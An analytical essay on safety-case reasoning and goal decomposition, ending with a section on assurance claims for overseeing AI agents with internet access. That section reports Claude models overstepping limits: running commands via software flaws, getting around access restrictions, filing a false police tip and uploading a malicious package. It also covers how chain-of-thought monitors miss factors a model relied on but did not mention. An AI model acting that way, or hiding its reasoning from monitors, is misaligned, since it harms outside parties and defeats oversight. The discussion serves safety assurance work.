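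The slip may be only a printing error, but few readers of a safety argument would notice it, and a program that checks the logic would take the formula as written. Brunel and Cazin knew that most readers would struggle, and noted that the argument has to convince a certification authority, not a specialist in temporal logic. Graydon objects that Brunel and Cazin did not show that the formal argument was clear, that the whole argument could be formalised, or that informal arguments are often invalid.

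### Should every step be a proof?

Most safety arguments, in Graydon's view, contain reasoning like this: the engineers searched adequately for hazards, they dealt acceptably with each hazard they found, and therefore they have dealt acceptably with all hazards. This step is inductive, meaning that the premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. An accident caused by a hazard the engineers missed would refute the conclusion even if both premises were true. If the first premise were "the engineers have identified all hazards", the step would be deductive, and true premises would guarantee a true conclusion.

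Rushby wants every interior step, from subclaims to a claim, to be deductive. Doubt would then remain only at the bottom, where evidence supports the lowest claims, including those about assumptions. Reviewers would weigh that evidence and, if it is strong enough, treat the claim as settled. One reason is that a reviewer of a deductive step only has to decide whether the subclaims imply the claim. Reviewers can also check these steps one at a time, which matters because assurance arguments are often too large for anyone to grasp as a whole. He also argues that with inductive steps, authors are tempted to keep adding supporting claims, and nobody can tell when there are enough.

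He also argues that the doubt in an inductive step can't be estimated. Some missing premise would make the step deductive. If the argument's writers know what it is, they should add it, and if they don't, they can't judge how much it matters. This goes too far, because people can sometimes measure a gap without knowing what is in it. For example, the list of pre-crash scenarios that Salay and colleagues used for perception errors covers 99.4 per cent of reported crashes, which gives some idea of the size of the remainder. Rushby could fairly reply that the figure should then go into the argument as a premise.

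Treating claims as settled has its own drawback, because small doubts accumulate. If an argument depends on 100 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 per cent. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024), which proposes building arguments from contracts between components, faces the same difficulty. It argues that justified confidence in the premises and the inference is enough for confidence in the conclusion, with no separate argument about confidence. That works only if the total doubt is small, so a large argument needs stronger evidence for each claim than a small one.

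Graydon objects that rewording the hazard premise only moves the induction. The engineers are no surer that their list is complete. Rushby would agree, since he wants the uncertainty in a premise where reviewers can see it. The coverage claim of a split by case is such a premise.

His main concern is the practical drawbacks of formalizing the argument. Engineers use a safety argument throughout a system's life, and its readers include managers, assessors, and operators who change procedures. Many of them can't read formal logic. A proof can connect a program to its specification because both are formal texts, but somebody has to translate a claim about a hospital or a runway into formal text first.

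This objection applies to symbols more than to deduction. The hospital arguments above are in plain English, and their steps are meant to be deductive, so an organisation could adopt Rushby's rule without writing any formulas. Rushby is sceptical about generating arguments automatically from proofs, and would treat a formal proof about software as one item of evidence. He also calls his proposal radical and says it remains to be seen whether it is feasible.

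Neither side has much empirical evidence. Graydon searched four digital libraries and selected 20 papers that proposed formalising assurance arguments. Few made explicit claims about the benefits, and none supported such a claim with substantial evidence. He selected the papers alone and looked at only the first 60 results, at most, of the longest searches, so he may have missed some. The survey is also more than ten years old.

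Greenwell and colleagues examined three industrial safety cases and found logical fallacies in all of them. The two reviewers of each safety case found considerably different flaws. These findings are a good reason to distrust unaided review, but they don't show that a formal check would have done better, because a program can find a case missing from a list but can't determine whether a bed sensor works.

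An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would take several real systems and write each safety argument in three versions: an ordinary one, one with deductive steps in plain English, and one in symbols that a program checks. They would plant the same faults in all three, such as a missing case, a link that doesn't meet the next, delays that exceed the deadline and a false assumption. Engineers, operators and assessors would review them. If reviewers found more of the faults in the same time with the deductive versions, that would be evidence for Rushby's view. If reviewers of the symbolic version found the missing case but overlooked the false assumption more often, Graydon's doubts would be justified. The time needed to write each version would also matter.

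### Research since 2019

Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, surveyed about two decades of research on reusable patterns for safety designs and safety arguments. They found little research on how to decompose the safety of a whole system into separate local concerns. Few of the studies included practical evaluations or used formal methods to assess their patterns. Gleirscher and Kugele's list of open questions includes the one that divides Rushby and Graydon. They suggested that proofs based on models of a system's behaviour could help justify the splits in GSN arguments.

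Some later work goes in that direction. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) proposed using machine-checked logic to guard against fallacies in assurance arguments, though they granted that the arguments are mainly for human readers. The infusion-pump study uses a behavioural model much as the survey suggested, but it splits a property of one device, not the safety of a whole hospital system. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) focus on confidence. The formal work on splits is still weakest in practical evaluation. Murphy and colleagues want to test their method with industrial assurance engineers, whose processes may be harder to formalise than an example the researchers designed themselves.

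## When the subgoals do not add up to the safety goal

If a split is complete and its assumptions are true, the safety goal holds whenever every subgoal does. If the goal fails even though every subgoal holds, either an assumption was false or the subgoals never implied the goal. Both problems are hard to notice in advance because each team can test its own part and find that it meets its subgoal.

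### Accidents in which every part did its job

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe several accidents of this kind and ask after each one which component failed. In one, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, the software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as very sensitive sensors on the legs signalled a landing. Unfolding the legs also set off the sensors. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running then. Its developers started it early to even out the processor load. It treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. The software met its requirement, LegSignal ⇒ ○ EnginesOff, but the assumption LegSignal ⇒ Landed was false while the legs were unfolding.

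Sometimes designers overlook something that can affect the quantity they care about. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The devices worked as designed, but the designers had not considered ferries. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ship's motion triggered all the devices, and the ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

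In other cases two reasonable rules combine badly. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. Reverse thrust therefore stayed locked, as the design required. The pilots expected it to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to slow the aircraft. The power accelerated the aircraft instead, and it eventually hit a highway embankment.

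These categories overlap, since an overlooked influence always involves a false assumption, such as "only a thief would move a parked car". The difference matters when analysts look for the problem, because obstacle analysis starts from a goal or assumption that somebody has written down. Analysts need another way to find influences that nobody has mentioned.

### Tracing influences backwards

Black and Koopman designed Indirect Control Path Analysis for this purpose. They were particularly concerned with systems whose parts come from separate development teams. The analyst first traces back from the quantities in the safety goal to find which components can affect them and how each relates to the goal. The analyst then writes subgoals along these paths, following a goal coverage strategy.

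Take a constructed example, a car that must not speed up while the driver is pressing the brake pedal:

DriverBraking ⇒ ○ Acceleration ≤ 0

The analyst asks what affects the car's acceleration directly, then what affects each of those things, and so on:

| Quantity | What affects it directly |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | Engine torque, brake force, slope of the road |
| Engine torque | Engine controller |
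| Engine controller's commands | Accelerator pedal, cruise control, parking assistant |
| Brake force | Brake controller |
| Slope of the road | Nothing in the car |

Suppose the developers had split the goal into two subgoals: cruise control requests no torque while the driver is braking, and the brake controller brakes in proportion to the pressure on the pedal. The trace reveals two problems with this split. If the driver touches the pedal lightly while the parking assistant is requesting torque, both subgoals hold and the car may still speed up. It may also speed up on a steep hill with no torque.

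The formal model's rule that each variable has at most one controlling agent does not prevent this. The engine controller alone sets the torque, but no agent sets the acceleration, which results from torque, braking and slope together. The trace can also include only what the analyst knows about. For example, the table leaves out a second car pushing from behind.

The analyst then has to decide which components will cover each path. For engine torque, there are at least three arrangements:

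| Arrangement | Subgoals while the driver is braking | What a single fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| One component covers every path | The engine controller delivers no torque | A fault in the engine controller can leave every path open |
| Each source covers its own path | The accelerator pedal, cruise control and parking assistant request no torque | A fault in one source opens its path |
| Both | All of the above | No single fault delivers torque |

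The second arrangement also depends on the list of sources being complete. If another team adds a remote-parking feature, the existing subgoals do not cover it, whereas the engine controller would block its requests too. In the third arrangement, the torque stays at zero even if the analyst removes one of the two layers, which deliberately breaks the minimality condition for refinements. Minimality keeps requirements short, but for safety, redundancy is often worth the extra requirements.

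All these subgoals are stricter than the original goal, which allows torque as long as the car does not speed up. They can be stricter because completeness requires only that the subgoals imply the goal. To imply it, they still need another subgoal that the brakes at least cancel the effect of the slope. Each agent must also be able to realize its own, stricter subgoal. The engine controller can realize its subgoal if it monitors the brake pedal and sets the torque.

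A driver starting on a hill may want to build up torque before releasing the brake, and the strict new rule prevents this. The analyst could instead allow any torque that the brakes can overcome. The engine controller would then need data on the brake force and the slope, so the more permissive subgoal requires more monitoring.

### Composable and emergent goals

Tracing influences cannot guarantee that the resulting subgoals are sufficient. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, distinguish composable from emergent behaviour and give mathematical definitions of both. One simple way to draw such a distinction uses the completeness condition for refinements. A goal G is composable from a set of subgoals if they meet that condition. It is emergent relative to them if they imply it only with a further condition X, which the analysts have not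 identified or cannot assign to anyone:

G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ Dom ∧ X ⊨ G

Whether a goal counts as emergent in this sense depends partly on what the analysts know. Before they notice the parking assistant, the condition that it requests no torque is part of X. Afterwards they can make that condition a subgoal.

Black and Koopman also identify special cases in which a partial decomposition of an emergent safety goal is possible. The logic of refinement suggests two ways in which an incomplete split can help:

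- The subgoals may be necessary for the goal without being sufficient. Any broken subgoal then means that the goal has failed too. Monitors on the subsystems never raise a false alarm about the goal, but they can miss failures.
- The subgoals may be sufficient only in some circumstances, such as on level roads. The developers can then claim the goal for level roads and have to find another way to ensure it on hills.

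To see how such a split behaves in practice, Black and Koopman applied Indirect Control Path Analysis to a semi-autonomous car and derived goals for its key subsystems. They then monitored the system goals and the subsystem goals together while an implementation of the vehicle was running. Each comparison of the two levels has four possible results:

| | Every subgoal holds | A subgoal fails |
|---|---|---|
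| The system goal holds | No problem detected | The subgoal is stricter than necessary, or something else made up for the failure |
| The system goal fails | False negative: the subsystem monitors miss the failure | The subsystem monitors detect a problem and help to locate it |

The subsystem monitors detected some failures of the system goals but missed others. Black and Koopman concluded from these false negatives that the subgoals did not fully compose the original goal. If the monitors work correctly, one false negative is enough to establish this, because the subgoals held while the goal failed. It does not show whether the developers left out a subgoal or relied on a false assumption. A test without false negatives would be much weaker evidence that the split is complete, since an influence missing from the subgoals might not have affected the system during the test.

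Monitoring at both levels also exposed safety-related errors that testers might not have noticed. In the constructed example, the parking assistant might request torque for a tenth of a second while the driver is braking hard. The car keeps slowing down, so the driver feels nothing and the system monitor reports nothing. But the subsystem monitor records an error that could make the car speed up the next time the driver brakes gently.

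### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, takes a stronger position. "Safety is a system property, not a component property", she writes in a passage from her book *Engineering a Safer World* that *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes, and she concludes that engineers must control it at the level of the system. According to Leveson and Thomas, analysing components separately and combining the results works only under four assumptions:

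- The components operate independently.
- Each component behaves the same way alone as it does within the system.
- Feedback loops and other indirect interactions do not affect the components.
- Analysts can examine interactions in pairs and combine the results.

The weight of an object meets all four, because adding the weights of its pieces gives the right answer, but safety often does not. One manufacturer calculated that cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft's smoke-removal system relied on electrically operated valves. The battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so they could not direct the smoke out of the cabin. Analysing the battery and the valves separately would not have revealed that a battery malfunction could also disable the valves.

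The second assumption can fail even for identical parts. Rudder pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots braked longer and harder than necessary. Better feedback would remove the cause of the breakages, which stronger pedals would leave in place.

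Leveson treats safety as a control problem instead. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, acts on a process, receives feedback and relies on a model of the process's current state. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would prevent the hazards. "Aircraft fly too close together" is a hazard, and its constraint is that they keep a minimum distance.
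2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, their commands and their feedback.
3. Examine how each command could lead to a loss, and write constraints that prevent this.
4. Work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why the system might not carry out a safe one.

In the Moscow accident, the command "increase engine power" was safe on the runway if reverse thrust had deployed and unsafe if it had not. The third step would direct an analyst to that difference. In the fourth, the analyst would ask how the pilots could tell whether reverse thrust had deployed.

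The objection applies more directly to adding up component failure rates than to splitting goals. Goal refinement also begins with the whole system, and its accuracy and actuation goals concern the connections between parts. STPA's constraints on individual controllers work much like subgoals. The main practical difference is that STPA requires analysts to draw the feedback loops and consider what happens when a controller's model is wrong. Analysts can include both in a goal graph, but they don't have to consider either to prove a split complete.

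Leveson and Thomas also challenge proofs of completeness with an example from a paper by Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Several aircraft functions receive a signal called "flaps extended". It could mean that the wing flaps have left the "up" position, that they have reached the first extended position, which may take another 5 to 10 seconds, or that the pilot's lever is in an extended position. If the developers of the flap controller switch the signal from flap position to lever position, the interface document stays the same. But after a hydraulic failure, the signal may now indicate extended flaps when the flaps have not moved.

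A proof that uses the name FlapsExtended remains formally valid after this change, even though the name now means something else. Goal refinement can partly remedy this by giving each function that uses the signal an accuracy goal, which defines what the signal must mean. The function's developers can then check every change against that goal. Bartley and Lingberg point out that the people who use the signal have to assess the effect of a change, because the flap experts do not know what the other functions need.

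Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the accident scenarios that traditional methods found, and many more, at lower cost. Leveson developed STPA, and for details they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops. The comparisons involve methods such as fault trees, not goal refinement with obstacle analysis, so they don't show whether STPA would find more scenarios than goal refinement would.

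The approaches can also be combined. *Towards a Novel Approach to Railway Safety using STPA and Promise Theory* (Schaber, Mashkoor and Leuschel, 2025) extends STPA with a formal description of how railway subsystems depend on one another to meet their safety responsibilities. The objection also does not imply the sociologist Charles Perrow's conclusion that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) calls that conclusion too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy Perrow considered.

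### Two safe agents and a forbidden capability

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, presents a mathematical version of the claim that safe parts can form an unsafe whole. It concerns AI systems made of several agents and tools. Each agent starts with a set of capabilities. Rules of the form S → T mean that anyone who has every capability in S can also obtain those in T. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything obtainable from A by applying the rules repeatedly. If F is the set of forbidden capabilities, A is safe when

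cl(A) ∩ F = ∅

The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three capabilities. Suppose u₁ is reading customer records, u₂ is sending messages outside the company, and the forbidden capability f is leaking customer records. The only rule is {u₁, u₂} → {f}. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

An agent that can only read records is safe, and so is one that can only send messages. If they work together, they can leak the records.

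The model assumes that the agents can pool their capabilities, which they could not do without a way to exchange information. It also assumes that agents keep capabilities once they acquire them, which would not hold for a permission that expires. Safety depends only on whether a forbidden capability is reachable, however unlikely anyone is to use it. Finally, at least one rule must combine capabilities from both agents. If every rule needed only one capability, the pair could reach only what one of them could already reach alone.

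Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades, but concludes that checking components individually can never guarantee the safety of the whole, however carefully people design them. This is true if the check is only that each agent alone cannot reach anything forbidden, but not for every check on individual agents.

Checking agents one at a time can still establish safety, because another theorem in the paper shows that every subset of a safe set is safe. The designers can choose one safe set S for the whole system and check that each agent's capabilities lie within it. The combined capabilities of any group of agents then also lie within S and are therefore safe. In the example, S could be {u₁}, so no agent may send messages outside the company. The designers have to consider the whole system to choose S, but each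 check involves only one agent. The rule is again too restrictive, since it also bans an agent that sends newsletters in a system where no agent reads customer records.

The theorem proves that unsafe combinations are possible, but it does not show that they are common. Spera examined 900 recorded tasks in which AI agents used several tools, and found that 42.6 per cent included a step that needed more than one capability at once. Such steps are usually harmless. In the paper's travel-booking example, an agent needs both flight and hotel search results to work out the best price. The percentage therefore measures how often capabilities combine, whether or not the result is forbidden.

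Another of the paper's theorems, that the gain from adding a capability never increases as the set grows, is false. In the three-capability example, adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, but adding it to {u₁} gains two, u₂ and f. The paper's performance guarantee for a method of choosing new capabilities depends on this theorem, so it is left unproven. The result about unsafe combinations doesn't depend on the theorem and is unaffected. Spera's company also has a commercial interest in the work, since a provisional patent covers the methods.

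### A claim and a monitor for the whole system

Defenders of decomposition can accept all these examples and still split goals, provided they also check the original goal directly. Spera's own framework lets designers do this for a group of agents by combining the agents' capabilities and computing the closure of the whole set, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule system. In the example, this reveals that the group can leak customer records. The check depends on a complete list of rules, so it cannot detect a combination that nobody has described.

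A runtime monitor has an advantage here because it can detect a bad result whatever the cause. In the car, a monitor could compare signals from the brake pedal and an accelerometer, and cut engine torque if the car speeds up while the driver is braking. This would work whether the torque came from cruise control, the parking assistant or a feature the analysts didn't know about. It would not help on a steep hill, where the car can speed up without engine torque, unless the monitor could also apply the brakes.

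The monitor needs its own claim and evidence in the assurance argument. It also reacts only after the original goal has failed. If the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared and the monitor takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the car gains 0.6 metres per second, or about 2 kilometres an hour. If the developers accept that gain, they have to weaken the top claim to allow it. Otherwise, the monitor has to act on an earlier warning sign, such as rising torque, which will cause more needless interventions.

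The monitor helps much less if it can fail from the same cause as the parts it backs up. If most unwanted acceleration comes from a broken pedal sensor and the monitor uses the same sensor, the monitor will miss most of these failures.

A monitor for the whole system still checks only properties that somebody has specified. Rushby's *Emergent Misbehavior* describes developers who verify every component as well as properties P, Q and R of the complete design. The system then fails because of a property S that they did not consider. Some such properties make sense only for the whole system. For example, a traffic jam can form without any obstruction. A monitor in each car that checks the distance to the car ahead would not report the jam, and neither would a monitor for the whole road that checks only for collisions.

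## Claims about monitoring and controlling AI systems

AI companies use monitors to watch models that can browse websites, run commands and send messages without a person approving each step. A company that runs such a model may want to claim that it can stop the model before the model does serious harm. As with the goals for the mine pump, this raises the questions of whether the agent responsible can observe everything the goal depends on and whether it can set everything the goal constrains.

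### An illustration: a model with internet access

The claim analysed here is invented for illustration. Suppose a company lets an AI model do office work on the open internet and claims that "harmful actions on outside systems are stopped before lasting damage". An outside system is any computer or online service that belongs to someone else. The overseer, made up of a monitoring program and an on-call member of staff, can read a log of the model's actions and the reasoning the model writes down before acting. It can also block an action, end the session or withdraw the model's passwords.

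Let Harmful(a) mean that the model carries out a harmful action *a*, and let D(a) be the time from the action until its damage becomes lasting. The claim is then an Achieve goal whose deadline depends on the action:

Harmful(a) ⇒ ◊≤D(a) Undone(a)

If the overseer refuses to run an action, the action never happens and cannot break the goal. For actions that do happen, the overseer has several gaps:

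| What the goal involves | What the overseer has instead | What the overseer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the owner of the outside system allows the action | The wording of the task and of the website | Monitorability |
| What the action changes on the outside system | The reply that the system sends back | Monitorability |
| Why the model acts | The reasoning that the model writes down | Monitorability |
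| Whether anyone has already relied on the result | Nothing | Monitorability |
| Whether the outside system returns to its earlier state | A way to contact the owner | Controllability |

The overseer has a good deal of control over the model, but the goal is about what happens on somebody else's computer. The deadline D(a) is a further difficulty because it can depend on later events. If the model posts a false notice, the damage becomes lasting when somebody acts on it, which could happen within a minute or never. The company therefore has to replace D(a) with a cautious estimate for each kind of action. It also needs a separate claim about models that are harmful only in combination.

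### From the action to its effect

For actions that somebody can undo, the company could argue along a chain:

Harmful(a) ⇒ ◊≤d₁ HarmVisible(a)

HarmVisible(a) ⇒ ◊≤d₂ Flagged(a)

Flagged(a) ⇒ ◊≤d₃ OwnerTold(a)

OwnerTold(a) ⇒ ◊≤d₄ Undone(a)

HarmVisible(a) means that the log contains an entry from which a reader could tell that the action is harmful. A milestone that required only an entry would be too weak, for the same reason that the hospital alarm had to include the bed number. The link from action to record therefore has two parts, which need different evidence:

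| Link | Who answers for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record: the log contains every action | Logging software | Obtainable, by comparing the log with network traffic |
| Visibility: the entry for a harmful action reveals the harm | No agent | **Missing** |
| Detection: the monitor flags such an entry in time | Monitoring program | Partial, from tests with planted examples |
| Intervention: after a flag, the session ends and the owner hears of it | Control software and staff | Obtainable, through drills |
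| Effect: the owner then undoes the action | Owner of the outside system | **Missing** |
| The delays fit: d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ ≤ D(a) | Whoever sets the time limits | **Missing** until someone estimates d₄ and D(a) |

Planted examples can show how often the monitor catches harm that its developers thought of, but they provide much less evidence about other kinds of harm. The effect link is also weak, because the owner has made no agreement with the company and may not answer the phone or keep backups.

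Suppose the model deletes files from a server whose owner keeps backups for 30 days. If logging takes a minute, review takes up to a week, finding the owner takes a day and restoring the files takes two, the whole chain takes about ten days. That is well within the 30 days, so the goal holds. If the company reviews its logs only once every three months, the backup may be gone before anyone looks for it. The company could then still learn from the incident, but it could not claim to have stopped the damage.

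### Actions that nobody can undo

When an action does lasting damage at once, D(a) is zero and the chain cannot work, however fast the monitor is. The company has to prevent the action instead. This suggests a split by case, with one subgoal for reversible actions and another for the rest:

Harmful(a) ∧ Reversible(a) ⇒ ◊≤D(a) Undone(a)

□ ¬(Harmful(a) ∧ ¬Reversible(a))

Every action is by definition either reversible or irreversible, but it can be hard to tell which, because that depends on the outside system. The company can instead sort actions by something it can observe, which is whether they are on a list of actions that its engineers have checked and consider reversible. The model may take listed actions without approval, but must wait for the overseer to approve any others. Unfamiliar actions then fall into the stricter case, which slows the work.

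A version of the list might look like this:

| Kind of action | Treatment | Claim that still lacks evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | Allow | Reading it does no harm |
| Changing a shared document that keeps old versions | Allow, then review | Nobody relies on the change before the review |
| Reading data behind a password or a fee | Approve first | The approver can tell whether the owner allows it |
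| Submitting a form or sending a message | Approve first | The approver can tell whether the content is true and welcome |
| Running commands on somebody else's server | Approve first | The approver can foresee the effects |
| Anything else | Approve first | The software recognises that the action is not on the list |

Requiring approval before the system acts removes the deadline for intervening, but the approver still has to recognise harm, and has to do so before seeing any effect. If hundreds of requests arrive each hour, a human approver will probably start accepting them without much thought, so the claim also needs evidence about workload.

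### A false tip and an open-ended link

The forms row has a real counterpart. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described four kinds of unintended action. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and got around limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

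On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model had been inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, as CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

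In the illustration's terms, the links from the record to the owner had no effective time limit. Anthropic eventually told the owner, which met the goal because the goal had no deadline. But a false tip can mislead an investigation on the day a detective reads it, so a useful deadline would have been a few hours at most.

The tip did no such damage because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Black and Koopman's comparison of system goals and subgoals covers this kind of result, in which a subgoal fails and something else makes up for the failure. An assurance argument could not have relied on the spam filter, because Anthropic did not control it and had no evidence of how well it worked.

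The instructions also "did not rule out form submissions", as Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic, though they barred the model from opening or using accounts, buying anything, giving out personal details or sending anything destructive. A list of forbidden actions permits anything its authors forget to include. If the instructions had instead listed the permitted actions, submitting a form that nobody had thought about would have required approval.

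Earlier incidents show how a false assumption can make monitoring seem unnecessary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If "test machines cannot reach the internet" had been true, the models could not have harmed outside systems, and the whole chain would have been unnecessary.

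Finding these incidents took a long time even though the records existed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. This search missed another set of transcripts in which models had internet access, one of which contained an incident from January 2026, and Anthropic did not identify that set until August. It had relied on AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly, but their search did not cover every case.

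Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan selected 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to establish a detection rate. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

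In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a later safeguard that combines detection and intervention. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into types, looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly gain internet access. It blocks a flagged action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking suits irreversible actions because it leaves no gap between the action and the response. But these criteria would not obviously cover the police form, since that model was supposed to have internet access.

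The company also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Like leaving the mine pump on forever, this secures the goal by giving up what the agent could otherwise do. This is sensible while the detection link lacks evidence, but it works only if the access is really off, which was also assumed in the misconfigured tests.

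### Written reasoning as a stand-in

The tip began "I may have information regarding this case", which a genuine witness could have written, so its wording alone did not show that the sender had seen nothing. To recognise the harm, an overseer would have needed to know what the model was doing and why.

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It is tempting to treat it as the model's reasons, but it is only an observable stand-in for the computation that produces the answer. An argument that relies on it needs an accuracy goal. For a factor *x*, such as an instruction or a hint in the prompt, the goal is

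ReliedOn(x) ⇔ Mentioned(x)

Researchers usually call this property faithfulness. As with the wheel sensor, the two ways it can fail have different consequences. The overseer may miss a harmful action if the model relies on something it does not mention, and may stop a harmless action if the model mentions something it did not rely on.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) restricts the goal to mentioning the key factors that influenced the computation of the answer, because no text of reasonable length could mention every factor. This makes the goal achievable, but somebody has to decide which factors count as key.

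In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. However good it was, a monitor that read only the reasoning would therefore have missed at least 75 per cent of these cases for Claude and 61 per cent for DeepSeek. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence of the rates for current models. Using a hint in a quiz is also very different from attacking a server, which may take more steps and leave more traces in the reasoning.

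Later tests allow for the fact that a model might have reached the hinted answer anyway. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives one such method, which compares runs with and without an intervention, for instance a hint. X = 1 means that the intervention is present, Y = 1 that the model passes the task, and Z = 1 that the monitor attributes the result to the intervention. The score is

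min( P(Z = 1 given X = 1 and Y = 1) / R, 1 )

where R is the smallest share of the successful runs that the intervention can have caused.

In a hypothetical example, a model passes 30 of 100 runs without a hint and 80 of 100 with it. The hint must account for at least 50 of the 80 passes, so R is 50/80, or 0.625. If the monitor flags 40 of the 80, the score is 0.5/0.625, or 0.8.

The score measures only half of the accuracy goal, so a safety argument would also need a measure of false alarms. A monitor that flagged all 80 passes would get the maximum score of 1, even if 30 of those flags were false alarms. A monitor that flagged only 50 passes would also score 1, even if as many as 30 of them were not caused by the hint, because nobody can tell which individual passes the hint caused.

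The score also combines two links of the chain. Z is the monitor's output, so the score could be low because the reasoning omitted the hint or because the monitor overlooked it. A better monitor helps only with the second problem. The same paper compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or all the messages. If a monitor that sees only the reasoning misses a hint and one that sees all the messages catches it, the reasoning probably omitted it.

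A model's written reasoning can fail to reveal what a monitor needs to see, even when the task is too hard for the model to solve without writing out intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports the first demonstrated failures under that condition, using a score that requires the reasoning to be monitorable only when it is necessary. Necessary reasoning can evidently still leave out a key factor. The demonstration doesn't establish how often this happens, but a safety case can no longer assume that reasoning is monitorable just because the task is hard. It needs measurements of monitorability for the model and the kinds of action it covers, and new ones whenever the developers change the model.

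### How published safety cases divide the top claim

The illustration starts from one kind of harm. Published proposals for AI safety cases start from broader claims and divide them in several ways.

Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, shaped much of the early work. They begin with a decision to deploy a system in a particular setting for a particular period, and define the catastrophes to avoid. They then divide the whole arrangement of models, people and infrastructure into subsystems, assess each, and finally assess how the subsystems might cause a catastrophe together. For the claims about the models themselves, they distinguish four arguments:

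- Inability: the models could not cause a catastrophe even without safeguards.
- Control: safeguards would stop them.
- Trustworthiness: they would not cause one even if they could.
- Deference: AI advisers that are themselves credible judge the models safe.

These are alternative ways to support a claim, like the branches of an OR-refinement, although a developer can combine them. The internet claim is a control argument. An inability argument would not need its monitoring links, but inability becomes harder to argue as models improve.

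Researchers at the University of York divide the argument by level. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, use four linked arguments, written in GSN:

| Argument | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI ethics | Trade-offs between safety and other values, such as privacy and fairness |
| AI system safety | Hazards of the wider system, and controls such as redundancy, monitoring and human oversight |
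| Purpose-specific model | Training and test data, and safety requirements for a model with one job |
| General-purpose model | Risks from particular capabilities, and evidence from evaluations, audits and attempts to provoke bad behaviour |

Like ISCaP for perception, this structure tries to connect claims about a model with claims about the system around it. One of its examples is software that recommends treatments for sepsis. A doctor might worry that, for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, the software will needlessly recommend a drug that raises it. The developers can penalise the model for this during training, so a clinical claim leads to a technical one. In the illustration, the system argument would contain the whole chain from action to effect, and tests of the model would support the chain's detection link.

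*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates instead of one top-level structure. It classifies claims as assertion-based, constraint-based or capability-based, and arguments as demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based or normative. It also lists seven families of evidence, including experiments, formal methods and field data. The categories may overlap, because they describe ways of reasoning rather than parts of a system. Whoever writes the safety case therefore still has to show that the subclaims cover the claim, because choosing a template doesn't show this.

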